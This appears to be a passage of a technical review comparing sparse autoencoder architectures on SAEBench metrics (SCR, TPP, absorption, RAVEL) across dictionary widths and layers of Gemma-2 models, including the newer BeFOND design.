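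Bussmann and colleagues varied the strength of the nesting in 65k dictionaries trained on 200 million tokens. One variant gave more weight to the loss of the full dictionary and less to the losses of the small ones. Another used three nested sizes instead of five. Both changes made the SAE more like BatchTopK and worsened its absorption and SCR scores. This is good evidence that nesting causes the higher SCR scores, but it doesn't show that nesting raises them by reducing absorption.

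The losses of the larger dictionaries normally adjust the early latents too, because each larger reconstruction includes the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues blocked this influence in a third variant, which reduced absorption at low L0 but worsened SCR. Less absorption therefore doesn't guarantee better removal of a concept.

Ghosh and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. As L0 rises from 80 to 160, the absorption gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka shrinks from 0.23 to 0.06, but Matryoshka's SCR lead shrinks only from 0.17 to 0.15. Absorption of first letters therefore can't explain most of the lead at an L0 of 160. Gender and sentiment may still suffer from more absorption than first letters do, or they may split into many latents without leaving gaps in a general one, and the spelling test would miss both.

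Results from longer training also suggest that the sparsity objective gradually fragments concepts in ordinary SAEs. After 5 million tokens, the designs with an L0 of about 80 had similar SCR scores, at 0.33 for BatchTopK, 0.37 for JumpReLU and 0.40 for Matryoshka. After 500 million, BatchTopK and JumpReLU had fallen to about 0.26, while Matryoshka had risen to 0.43. Most of Matryoshka's lead therefore came from the other designs getting worse. Chanin saw a similar pattern when testing SAEs at intervals during training. BatchTopK's SCR declined at most numbers of zeroed latents, while Matryoshka's declined only when 50 or more were zeroed. However, BatchTopK's SCR also fell at an L0 of 160, from 0.34 to 0.20, even though its first-letter absorption improved slightly.

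Matryoshka may instead score well because it contains a small dictionary. Its first 2,048 latents resemble a very narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs tend to do better on SCR. Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 80 scored 0.354 at 16k latents, which closes about half the gap to the 65k Matryoshka SAE. Narrow width may explain much of Matryoshka's lead, but not all of it, because a 16k Matryoshka SAE scored 0.459. A fairer test would use an ordinary SAE of about 2,000 latents. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of nearly that size for their analysis of the nested dictionaries, but used them to compare reconstruction and overlap between latents.

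This second explanation is partly compatible with the first. A narrow SAE keeps general latents whole because it has no room for the specific ones. Matryoshka would then do better because it keeps the same general latents within a large dictionary.

However, *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that narrow SAEs fail when features are correlated, because a latent picks up parts of other features that often occur with its own. The smallest nested dictionaries are narrow, so a latent for "female" might also contain a little of "nurse". Removing gender would then also remove information about the profession, which would lower SCR.

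Each of Matryoshka's latents may also have a larger effect on the activations, which could inflate its TPP lead. Bussmann and colleagues found that the early latents are active much more often than the later ones. Zeroing 20 frequent latents changes the activations more than zeroing 20 rare ones, and larger changes tend to raise TPP scores. This explanation is less convincing for SCR, where removing too much would also damage the profession classifier. The small RAVEL lead fits all of these explanations, because a trained mask can select as many latents as necessary, whether they are general fragments or rare ones.

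### Newer designs

If fragmentation lowers the scores, other methods of preventing it should help too. *SoftSAE* (2026) introduces an SAE that learns how many latents to use for each input. At five sparsity levels from 20 to 320, again at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, its SCR and TPP scores were comparable to Matryoshka's. It also reconstructed slightly better and had clearly less absorption at higher L0. Scores like Matryoshka's may therefore not require a loss in reconstruction.

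Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, attribute splitting and absorption to ordinary sparsity penalties treating each token separately. Their method adds a penalty computed over a whole batch. For each latent, it finds the other latent with the most similar direction and penalises the sum of the two latents' norms. A latent's norm is the square root of its summed squared activations over the batch. The penalty is stronger when the two directions are more similar.

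In the earlier example of 5 pig tokens and 15 tokens about other mammals, if the latents are separate, "mammal" fires on 20 tokens and "pig" on 5, so the norms add up to $\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{5} = 6.71$. With full absorption, "mammal" fires on 15 tokens and "pig" fires at 1.41 on 5, so the norms add up to $\sqrt{15}+\sqrt{10} = 7.04$. This penalty is therefore lower for separate latents, whereas the L1 penalty was lower for absorption (22 against 25).

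In this example the penalty is lowest, at 6.51, when the "pig" latent still carries about 37% of the "mammal" component on pig tokens, so the penalty doesn't favour complete separation. By Jin and colleagues' formula, this share shrinks as the general feature becomes stronger or more common relative to the specific one. At the median ratio they measured in trained SAEs, it would be about 10%. They report less splitting and absorption than in earlier designs, with reconstruction preserved.

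Absorption can also fall without any gain in SCR. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs with and without random masking. On Gemma-2-2B, masking reduced absorption at most sparsity levels, but SCR and TPP stayed about the same or, at a few levels, got slightly worse. On Pythia-160M, SCR improved or stayed about the same at every level. The Gemma result is weak evidence against the absorption explanation, because the unmasked SAEs already scored between 91% and 99% on the absorption test and had little room to improve.

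## Widening the dictionary from 4k to 65k latents

Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAEBench architecture at 4k, 16k and 65k latents. Matryoshka's lead is clearest at 65k, partly because most other designs get worse at isolating a concept as their dictionaries grow.

### What rises and what falls

Their main comparison, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averages each score over the SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. The table gives the direction of change from 4k to 65k latents.

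| | Other six designs | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | rises | rises |
| Automated interpretability | rises | rises |
| Absorption (lower is better) | gets worse | gets slightly worse |
| SCR, same number of latents zeroed | falls for most | generally rises |

SAEs of different designs are spread differently over this range of L0, so Karvonen and colleagues intend the averages for comparing widths within one design, not for ranking designs.

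Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can describe a latent. GPT-4o mini reads passages that activate the latent and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages will activate the latent. Ten of the passages are random and four come from text that activates the latent, so answering "no" every time would be right about 71% of the time.

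The score probably rises with width because more specific latents are easier to describe. "Fires on the name Lily" is simpler than a description covering every female word. The test rates each latent separately, so the score doesn't fall when a general latent splits into specific ones, as long as each is easy to describe. SCR depends on whether a few latents represent the whole concept, so the same split can raise this score and lower SCR.

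Karvonen and colleagues plot the SCR trend, and Ghosh and colleagues' retrained SAEs give an idea of its size. At an L0 of about 80 and with 20 latents zeroed, BatchTopK's score fell by 0.093 between 16k and 65k latents, while Matryoshka's fell by 0.026. A drop as small as Matryoshka's doesn't mean much, because Chanin estimates that two single runs have to differ by at least 0.031 with 10 latents zeroed, and by 0.086 with 500, before the difference is reliable. Matryoshka's lead still grew from about 0.11 to 0.17 because BatchTopK's score fell more.

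Bussmann and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. Matryoshka improved or held steady on almost every measure as width increased, while the other designs often declined. Like their other results, this isn't independent confirmation of SAEBench.

Karvonen and colleagues say that disentanglement scores typically fall as dictionaries widen, but SCR is the only such measure they discuss individually for these SAEs. They also report falling TPP scores in Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have up to a million latents.

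Karvonen and colleagues say on SAEBench's web page that no combination of width and sparsity did well on every measure before they added Matryoshka SAEs. They now suggest that a large Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50 to 150 may do well on all of them.

### When one gender latent becomes four

Karvonen and colleagues' preferred explanation is feature splitting. An invented example shows how it would lower SCR.

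Suppose a small dictionary has a single "female" latent. Its average activation is 4 on biographies of women and 0 on those of men, and each unit of activation changes the gender probe's output by 0.5, so its attribution score is $0.5 \times 4 = 2.0$. In a larger dictionary, that activation is split among four latents, with 40% on pronouns, 30% on first names, 20% on family words and 10% on women's organisations. If each also changes the probe's output by 0.5 per unit, their attribution scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

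Suppose an experimenter zeroes two latents in each dictionary. In the small one, this removes all the gender information, because "female" is one of the two. In the large one, the two latents cover only pronouns and first names, so zeroing them removes $1.4/2.0 = 70\%$ of it. The earlier SCR example had accuracies of 0.62 for the biased probe and 0.94 for the oracle probe. If the same accuracies apply here and accuracy recovers in proportion to the gender information removed, the small dictionary scores 1.0, while the large one reaches an accuracy of 0.844 and scores 0.7.

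With a budget of four, both dictionaries score 1.0. If splitting is this clean, a larger budget repairs the damage completely.

The outcome is different if the new latents are mixtures. Suppose the latents for family words and women's organisations also carry some information about nursing, and zeroing them lowers the profession probe's accuracy by 0.08. With a budget of four, the large dictionary scores $(0.94-0.08-0.62)/0.32 = 0.75$. Doubling the budget raised its score by only 0.05, and no budget will raise it to the small dictionary's score.

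*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the first kind of loss in a different setting, building a smaller SAE from a larger one. When a feature had split, keeping only the most important pieces lost part of what the original feature did.

Leask and colleagues, cited by Bussmann and colleagues, also provide more direct evidence that widening produces variants of existing latents. They found that when an SAE doubles in width, only about a third of the latents in the larger SAE represent new concepts. The rest cover much the same concepts as the smaller SAE's latents, but more sparsely.

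### A smaller share of the dictionary

The second explanation is that SCR puts wide dictionaries at a disadvantage, because a fixed number of latents is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. Twenty latents make up 0.49% of a 4k dictionary, 0.12% of a 16k dictionary and 0.03% of a 65k dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues gave this explanation in December 2024, when they released an early version of SAEBench. They called it "perhaps unsurprising" that smaller TopK SAEs were clearly better at low L0 when the number of latents was fixed.

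Zeroing a small share of the latents isn't a handicap in itself. If one latent holds all the information about gender, zeroing 20 latents is enough whether the dictionary has 4,000 others or 65,000. The share matters only if a concept needs more latents as the dictionary grows, which is what splitting means. The two explanations therefore overlap a good deal. They differ on whether zeroing more latents would make up the loss, as in the clean version of the gender example, or whether a wide dictionary's latents are less useful for the task.

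### Zeroing 5 to 500 latents

To test the second explanation, Karvonen and colleagues compared 16k and 65k dictionaries at all six of their budgets, from 5 to 500 latents. They report that the designs without nesting still did worse at the larger width and conclude that splitting or absorption may be the cause.

This shows that the fall isn't specific to a budget of 20. It is weaker evidence against the share explanation, because each comparison zeroes the same number of latents at both widths. Whether that number is 5 or 500, it is four times as large a share of the 16k dictionary as of the 65k one.

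A better control would scale the number of zeroed latents with the size of the dictionary. For example, 5 latents at 16k and 20 at 65k are the same share of each dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues ran both settings but don't compare them in their plot of the changes.

A rough calculation suggests that the budget could matter quite a lot. On a 65k Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer, Chanin measured an SCR of 0.174 with 10 latents zeroed and 0.351 with 500. If the score rises by the same amount each time the budget doubles, a fourfold increase adds about 0.06. BatchTopK's score fell by 0.09 between 16k and 65k in the retrained SAEs, so a budget four times as large might recover around two thirds of the loss. The slope comes from a different SAE, and the estimate assumes a steady rise between two points, so it shows only that the share explanation is still possible.

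The largest budgets should be the most informative, but they are also where SCR is least reliable. If latents split cleanly, a wide dictionary would catch up once the budget covered all the pieces. A gap that remained with 500 latents zeroed would therefore point to mixed latents, unless gender had split into hundreds of pieces. This is plausible because a 65k dictionary has room for a separate latent for every common first name. However, the ranking of the architectures breaks down at 500, and by Chanin's estimate any change smaller than 0.086 could be noise.

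Measurements of splitting don't establish how many latents a concept splits into. BatchTopK needed three latents per first letter at 65k, well within a budget of 20. However, the spelling test counts an additional latent only if it raises a classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03, and it stops at ten. The test would therefore miss most of a hundred latents that each covered 1% of a concept.

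Better evidence for mixed latents comes from Bussmann and colleagues' overlap test, which involves no budget. In this test, a second SAE rebuilds the first SAE's decoder directions from shared components. Across five widths from 2,304 to about 37,000 latents, the share of variance explained rose with width for BatchTopK and stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka. The second SAE was always a quarter as wide as the first, so it had more components at larger widths. That alone probably doesn't explain the rise for BatchTopK, because Matryoshka's second SAE grew in the same way and its share barely changed. BatchTopK's latents therefore seem to share more of their content as the dictionary grows, which a larger budget wouldn't fix.

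### The ReLU exception

The SAEBench paper is inconsistent about which architectures improve on disentanglement with scale. Its main text states that only Matryoshka does and that the designs without nesting got worse across budgets, but the caption of the plot showing those budgets states that both ReLU and Matryoshka improved.

The claims conflict partly because they differ in scope. The first is about disentanglement in general and appears in a discussion of widths from 4k to 65k, while the caption covers only SCR and starts at 16k. A ReLU SAE's scores could fall between 4k and 16k and then partly recover by 65k, which would fit both descriptions. But the claim that every design without nesting got worse across budgets refers to the same plot as the caption, so it still contradicts the caption and should have made an exception for ReLU.

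The exception doesn't make ReLU a good choice for wide dictionaries. According to the caption, ReLU had the lowest SCR scores and Matryoshka the highest, so a ReLU SAE could have improved noticeably since 16k and still be the worst of the seven. A design that starts with a low score also has less room to fall.

ReLU is a problem for the splitting explanation. Its absorption gets worse with width, as in the other ordinary designs, yet its SCR rises. Perhaps its concepts are already so scattered at 16k that further splitting does little harm. Sparsity may also explain the rise, since 16k and 65k ReLU SAEs with the same target L0 may end up with different actual L0s.

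Dead latents can also distort comparisons between widths, because a dictionary's effective width is the number of latents that still fire. In the December 2024 release, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. They believe the earlier ReLU SAEs had looked better because so many of their latents were dead. Counting live latents at each width would show whether dead latents also explain the ReLU exception.

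### Less data for each latent

Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, whatever its width. Compute grew in proportion to dictionary size, but the number of tokens per latent fell from about 122,000 at 4k to about 7,600 at 65k. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires nearly 10 million times during training in the smaller dictionary and about 610,000 times in the larger one, and many latents fire far less often. Some of the fall in SCR could therefore come from undertrained latents.

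This is unlikely to be the main cause. Karvonen and colleagues tested their 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs at intervals during training, and most of the improvement in many scores came in the first 50 million tokens. That is about 3,100 tokens per latent, less than half of what the 65k dictionaries received. Karvonen and colleagues caution that larger dictionaries may still benefit from more training.

Ghosh and colleagues and Chanin both saw SCR decline as ordinary designs trained for longer. Chanin trained two BatchTopK SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens, and with 10 latents zeroed, their scores fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. If that decline continued, a fully trained 65k dictionary would score even lower, and comparisons at a fixed token count would understate the effect of width. But nobody in these studies trained for long enough to be sure, since giving a 65k dictionary as much data per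 latent as the 4k one would take 8 billion tokens.

For loss recovered, by contrast, the shortage of data probably reduced the advantage of wide dictionaries. They reconstructed better even with a sixteenth of the data per latent.

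## Gemma Scope dictionaries at three depths

SAEBench's own SAEs for Gemma-2-2B all come from layer 12, so they can't show whether width has the same effects at other layers. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also ran the benchmark on Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. Google trained these dictionaries, with up to a million latents, at layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B. These layers are about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through each model.

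### Up to a million latents

The main width trends hold in both models. As dictionaries widen from 16k to a million latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability improve, while SCR, TPP and absorption get worse. Karvonen and colleagues found much the same in their own SAEs, which had up to 65k latents, so the trade-off persists at 16 times that width.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a 16k SAE with an L0 of 80 has an SCR score of 0.28 with 10 latents zeroed and 0.34 with 500, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. Chanin measured 0.174 and 0.351 on a 65k SAE at the same layer. The wider SAE is clearly worse with 10 latents zeroed but no worse with 500, as one would expect if gender and sentiment had split into more latents. However, this is only one pair of SAEs, and they may differ in L0.

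Gemma Scope can't isolate the effect of width, because Google trained the wider dictionaries on more tokens. The model card lists 4 billion tokens for the 16k SAEs, 8 billion for the 65k and 131k SAEs, and 16 billion for the million-latent SAEs. If SCR kept falling as fast as in Chanin's long training runs, 12 billion extra tokens would lower it by 0.40 to 0.78, more than the whole score of the 16k SAE. The decline must therefore slow at some point, but some of the apparent width effect could still come from training length. The million-latent SAEs also had only about 15,000 tokens per latent, compared with 244,000 at 16k, so their rarer latents may be undertrained.

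The available widths also differ between layers. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has seven widths, but layers 5 and 19 have only 16k, 65k and one million. Layers 9 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B have 16k, 131k and one million. With only three widths, a curve could miss a peak or a sudden drop between 65k and one million.

The effect of width can also depend on depth. Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can detect a concept using only the few latents whose average activations differ most between texts with and without it. In their December 2024 release, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries were strictly worse on this test in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, while results in later layers were mixed. The best L0 also varied considerably between layers. They suggest that this may reflect the more abstract features of later layers, and advise anyone proposing a new architecture to test it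 at several layers and sparsities.

### SCR and TPP at layers 9 and 31

Karvonen and colleagues report substantial variation between layers but don't describe a trend with depth for SCR or TPP. Neuronpedia lists exact scores for two well-matched SAEs in Gemma-2-9B, both with 16k latents. *GEMMA-2-9B · 9-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* covers the one at layer 9, which has an L0 of 105, and *GEMMA-2-9B · 31-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* covers the one at layer 31, which has an L0 of 118.

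| Latents set to zero | SCR, layer 9 | SCR, layer 31 | TPP, layer 9 | TPP, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

With 20 latents zeroed, SCR is about 50% higher at the later layer and TPP about 60% higher. Noise in the evaluation is unlikely to explain this. When Chanin repeated the tests on one SAE, the standard deviation with 20 latents zeroed was 0.005 for SCR and 0.004 for TPP. The small difference in L0 isn't enough to explain it either. In Ghosh and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs, doubling L0 multiplied TPP by about 2.4, which suggests that a 12% increase in L0 would raise TPP by around 15%.

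The gap between the layers narrows as the latent budget grows. The best SCR at any budget is 0.49 at layer 9 and 0.54 at layer 31, and TPP with 500 latents is almost the same at both layers. So the later SAE removes only slightly more of a concept in total, but it needs fewer latents. At layer 31, SCR falls from 0.54 to 0.40 between 50 and 500 latents, probably because the larger group also carries information about the profession. Comparing the layers only at 500 latents would make the earlier SAE look better.

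Each score comes from a single SAE, and two layers are too few to show whether the scores rise steadily or peak somewhere in between. Layer 20 would help settle this, but the SAEBench paper labels two of its Gemma-2-9B plots as layer 20 and none as layer 9, so one of the two is presumably layer 9.

### Why scores from different layers are hard to compare

A higher score at a later layer doesn't necessarily mean the SAE there is better, because the activations it describes are also different.

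Concepts can become stronger or weaker relative to each other from layer to layer, and this can change SCR scores. SCR divides the gain in accuracy by the accuracy gap between the biased probe and the oracle probe at the same layer. Suppose zeroing 20 latents raises accuracy by 0.08 at each of two layers. If the gap is 0.32 at the first layer and 0.16 at the second, the scores are 0.25 and 0.50. The gap depends on how much the biased probe relies on gender, which in turn depends on how prominent gender and profession are at that layer.

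There is little sign that concepts in general are easier to detect at layer 31. Neuronpedia reports that probes on the whole activation vector average 0.95 accuracy at layer 9 and 0.96 at layer 31. However, an average so close to the maximum could hide a change in the balance between two concepts.

Distance to the output matters for any test based on the model's answers. The clearest example is SAEBench's unlearning test, which measures how well a model can be made to fail questions about dangerous biology without harming its other knowledge. The experimenter finds latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on ordinary text, then sets 10 or 20 of them to a large negative value whenever they fire. Only settings that preserve at least 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, count towards the score.

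The SAE at layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B scores 0.29 on this test and the one at layer 31 scores 0.00. Karvonen and colleagues found near-zero scores at the last layer they tested in both models, at every width, and note that Farrell and colleagues had earlier found the same. By layer 31, the model may already have retrieved the relevant facts and moved them to the token where it produces the answer.

The strength of the intervention may also contribute to the drop. The test uses the same four negative values at every layer, the strongest being −200, but the average activation vector has a length of 124 at layer 9 and 444 at layer 31. If latent directions have length one, setting a latent to −200 adds a vector about 1.6 times as long as the average activation at layer 9, but less than half as long at layer 31. The activation lengths come from the base model, while the unlearning test uses the instruction-tuned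 version, so the comparison is approximate. Scaling the values to the average activation length at each layer would show how much of the drop is due to depth.

SCR and TPP avoid this problem because they rely on probes. Karvonen and colleagues adapted the absorption test for the same reason. The original version measured a latent's effect on the model's spelling, but that effect disappears in later layers. Their version works at any depth because it measures how much each latent contributes along the direction of a first-letter probe.

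Reconstruction also gets harder to judge with depth. The two SAEs explain almost the same share of the variance, 79% at layer 9 and 80% at layer 31, but replacing the activations with their reconstructions raises the model's loss by about 0.03 at layer 9 and 0.12 at layer 31. The squared error is about eight times larger at layer 31, though much of that increase comes from the activation vectors being longer there.

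Loss recovered barely reflects the difference in damage, falling from 99.7% to 98.8%. Zeroing the activations gives a loss of 12.44 at both layers, so the baseline doesn't distort this comparison. The poorer reconstruction would directly lower only one of the three disentanglement scores, RAVEL.

### Dividing by a same-layer baseline

A fairer comparison asks how much of the possible improvement an SAE achieves at its own layer:

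$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{S_{\text{SAE}} - S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{ref}} - S_{\text{floor}}}$$

$S_{\text{floor}}$ is the score of a simple alternative and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a strong reference method, both measured at the same layer as the SAE. A result of 0 means the SAE is no better than the simple alternative, and 1 means it matches the reference. Suitable choices depend on the test:

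| | Floor | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | the same number of raw entries | a probe on the whole vector |
| SCR | the same number of raw entries or principal components | the oracle probe, which scores 1 |
| TPP | the same number of raw entries or principal components | the drop when all information about the class is gone |
| RAVEL | an intervention that changes nothing | DAS |

Neuronpedia's figures are complete enough to calculate normalised scores for sparse probing. With one latent, the SAE at layer 9 reaches an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the best single raw entry and 0.95 for the whole vector. Its normalised score is $(0.81-0.69)/(0.95-0.69) = 0.46$. The corresponding figures at layer 31 are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.96, which give 0.38. With five latents, both layers score 0.57.

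Karvonen and colleagues report that sparse probing scores generally rise at later layers. This pair of SAEs doesn't show that trend, either in the raw accuracies or after normalising. The trend may be stronger in Gemma-2-2B or at other widths, but it would still be worth checking whether the raw entries improve by the same amount, since the rise would then not be due to the SAEs.

For TPP, the score with 500 latents can serve as a rough reference, because it is close to the ceiling of a little under 0.5. Twenty latents reach $0.11/0.43 = 26\%$ of that score at layer 9 and $0.18/0.42 = 43\%$ at layer 31, so the later layer still does better after this adjustment. This calculation can't establish whether the SAE is responsible. If information about profession becomes concentrated in a few directions in later layers, the score for 20 principal components might improve just as much.

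SAEBench includes a baseline that could test this. Karvonen and colleagues fitted principal components to 200 million activations and treated each component as a latent. They plotted the results alongside those of the SAEs but didn't use them to adjust scores between layers. For SCR, subtracting the baseline, as in the formula, is safer than dividing by it, because the baseline score can be near zero or negative, which would make the ratio meaningless.

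DAS is the natural reference for RAVEL. Suppose an SAE scores 0.70 at two layers, DAS scores 0.87 at one and 0.75 at the other, and doing nothing scores 0.50 at both. The SAE then achieves 54% of DAS's improvement over doing nothing at the first layer and 80% at the second. But at a layer where DAS scores only 0.52, an SAE score of 0.51 would count as 50%, and a change of 0.01 in the SAE's score could move the percentage to 0% or 100%.

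### RAVEL scores and newer collections

SAEBench has no published RAVEL results for Gemma Scope at the three depths. Karvonen and colleagues describe their layer plots as covering all eight measures but name only seven, omitting RAVEL. They added it to the benchmark in March 2025, after the first Gemma Scope evaluations. Neuronpedia's *sae-evals*, an early public store of the results, has folders for six kinds of test, but not RAVEL. Vafaii and colleagues included Gemma Scope SAEs in their October 2026 RAVEL tests, but only at layer 12.

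We therefore don't know how SAEBench's RAVEL score changes with depth. MIB used a different version of RAVEL and ran it at every layer, but with only one SAE per layer, so it can't show whether the effect of width depends on depth.

Running RAVEL on Gemma-2-9B SAEs at three depths would take only about two hours after setup. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports about 40 minutes per SAE, using 16k dictionaries and two data-centre graphics cards. The same paper ran SAEBench on SAEs for Qwen-2.5-3B. Absorption rose with the capacity of the SAE, and SCR and RAVEL became more fragile at the highest capacities. This supports the trade-off in a second model family, but for capacity rather than depth. Chanin notes that SAEBench's version of RAVEL has no Llama dataset, so a researcher would first have to build the test data for Llama models.

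*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) probably offers the best material for a new comparison. It describes SAEs for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of 16k and 256k latents. Four layers in each model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, also have 64k dictionaries and, for the residual stream, dictionaries with a million latents. The training penalty aims at a chosen L0, with targets of 10, 50 and 150 at these four layers, so sparsity should be easier to match across depths and widths than in the first Gemma Scope. The collection also includes SAEs trained from several random seeds for one combination of width and L0. Comparing these would show how much of a difference between layers could arise by chance.

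McDougall and colleagues evaluated reconstruction, how often latents fire and automated interpretability, but not SCR, TPP or RAVEL. In a 1-billion-parameter model, they found that higher L0 and greater width improved reconstruction but had little effect on interpretability. Because they trained the SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, the fall in SCR with width may be smaller than in the first Gemma Scope, or absent. They suggest using the collection to study open problems, including whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

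## RAVEL scores from 16k to 524k latents

In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues published RAVEL scores for SAEs of several widths at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The scores held steady or rose as width increased to 524k latents, unlike SCR, which falls as most dictionaries widen. Scores rose most for BeFOND, the new kind of SAE the experiment was meant to test.

### Training on 50 million tokens

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 50 million tokens from a version of The Pile, with three random seeds for BeFOND and five for each of the others. They first whitened the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. They also tested Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, which Google had trained on unwhitened activations from 4 billion tokens at a width of 16k and 8 billion at widths from 32k to 524k.

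BeFOND is less efficient than the gap in training data suggests. Working out how to whiten the activations took 500 million tokens, and BeFOND needs much more computation per token. With 524k latents and eight data-centre GPUs, BeFOND took 989 seconds to train on a million tokens, while BatchTopK took 70. In the time BeFOND took to train on 50 million tokens, BatchTopK could have trained on about 700 million.

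### Inference by repeated competition

In most SAEs, the encoder computes each latent from a single fixed projection of the activation. This causes trouble when directions overlap. If the directions for "Japan" and "Japanese language" are similar, an activation that contains only "Japan" also partly matches the language latent. BeFOND has no encoder. It gives each latent a probability $r_i$ of being on and adjusts all the probabilities together over several rounds. If the noise is the same in every dimension, the log-odds $u_i$ of latent $i$ change at the rate

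$$\dot{u}_i = d_i\cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2 - \sum_{j\neq i}(d_i\cdot d_j)\,r_j - \beta\,(u_i-u_i^0)$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction. The first term measures how well the latent matches the activation, and the second is a fixed cost for turning it on. The sum is the competition, which subtracts whatever other active latents already explain. The last term pulls the latent back towards its usual log-odds, $u_i^0$.

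For example, suppose the "Japan" and language directions each have a squared length of 16, their dot product is 12, $\beta=1$, and the usual log-odds are −3. The activation equals the "Japan" direction. Without competition, the log-odds settle at $16-8-3=5$ for "Japan" and $12-8-3=1$ for the language, or probabilities of 99% and 73%, so both latents turn on. With competition, the language latent's log-odds fall to about −11 and it stays off. In the tests on Gemma, BeFOND ran ten rounds and kept the latents with a probability above 0.5.

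BeFOND also uses a different learning rule, designed to compensate for how slowly rare latents learn. Under plain gradient descent, a latent that fires on 1 token in 10,000 learns about 100 times more slowly than one that fires on 1 in 100. The rule should help most in wide dictionaries, where more latents are rare.

### Cause and isolation at each width

The L0 in the table is the training target for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and the measured value for Gemma Scope. For Gemma Scope, the table shows only the best-scoring SAE at each width.

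| | Width | L0 | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 16k | not listed | 0.759 | 0.813 | 0.786 |
| BeFOND | 65k | not listed | 0.789 | 0.840 | 0.814 |
| BeFOND | 131k | not listed | 0.790 | 0.842 | 0.816 |
| BeFOND | 524k | not listed | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 16k | 400 | 0.692 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| BatchTopK | 65k | 800 | 0.712 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
| BatchTopK | 131k | 600 | 0.720 | 0.782 | 0.751 |
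| BatchTopK | 524k | 800 | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 16k | 400 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.731 |
| Matryoshka | 65k | 400 | 0.704 | 0.771 | 0.737 |
| Matryoshka | 131k | 400 | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.739 |
| Matryoshka | 524k | 400 | 0.708 | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| Gemma Scope | 16k | 445 | 0.721 | 0.777 | 0.749 |
| Gemma Scope | 65k | 297 | 0.702 | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Gemma Scope | 131k | 264 | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.749 |
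| Gemma Scope | 524k | 227 | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.756 |

BeFOND leads at every width, on both cause and isolation. At 524k, it leads BatchTopK by 0.079, far more than the standard deviation across training seeds, which is at most 0.005 for the averages in the table. BeFOND at 524k closes 88% of the gap between 0.5, the score for changing nothing, and 0.87, the supervised score from Karvonen and colleagues. Gemma Scope closes 69% and BatchTopK 67%.

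The other designs gain little from width. Matryoshka gives the cleanest comparison because its target L0 is 400 at every width. Its score rises by only 0.012 with 32 times as many latents. BatchTopK gains 0.019, but its L0 also doubles. Matryoshka has no clear advantage over BatchTopK here, which is expected because its lead in SAEBench often disappeared above an L0 of 200.

Competition between latents probably explains part of BeFOND's lead. RAVEL scores generally improved as Vafaii and colleagues increased the number of inference rounds from 1 to 40. The way BeFOND learns its dictionary probably matters too. Vafaii and colleagues also trained a simpler iterative model that used 20 rounds of inference but learned its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser. It scored below BatchTopK at every width, and only 0.685 at 524k latents, so repeated inference isn't enough by itself.

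L0 is harder to rule out, because the results give BeFOND's number of rounds but not its L0. Vafaii and colleagues also set the length of BeFOND's directions to 4 at 16k and 0.5 at 524k. BeFOND's latents are essentially on or off, so a latent with a shorter direction explains less of the activation, and the wide versions may need more active latents per token. This could explain some of BeFOND's rise with width, but it is unlikely to explain the whole lead, since doubling BatchTopK's target L0 from 400 to 800 at 65k added only 0.005 to its score.

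### Choosing L0

Vafaii and colleagues used a pilot run with a separate seed to choose two target L0s for each combination of architecture and width. They then trained five SAEs at each target and reported the target with the higher average RAVEL score. This gives BatchTopK and Matryoshka a slight advantage, because they chose the target using the same scores they reported.

Raising the target L0 usually improved scores slightly. Going from 200 to 400 raised Matryoshka's score from 0.718 to 0.731 at 16k and from 0.734 to 0.743 at 524k, but made no difference at 131k. These targets are all at or above the top of the usual range of 20 to 200. An SAE with an L0 of 800 is barely sparse, since it uses about one latent for every three entries in the activation vector.

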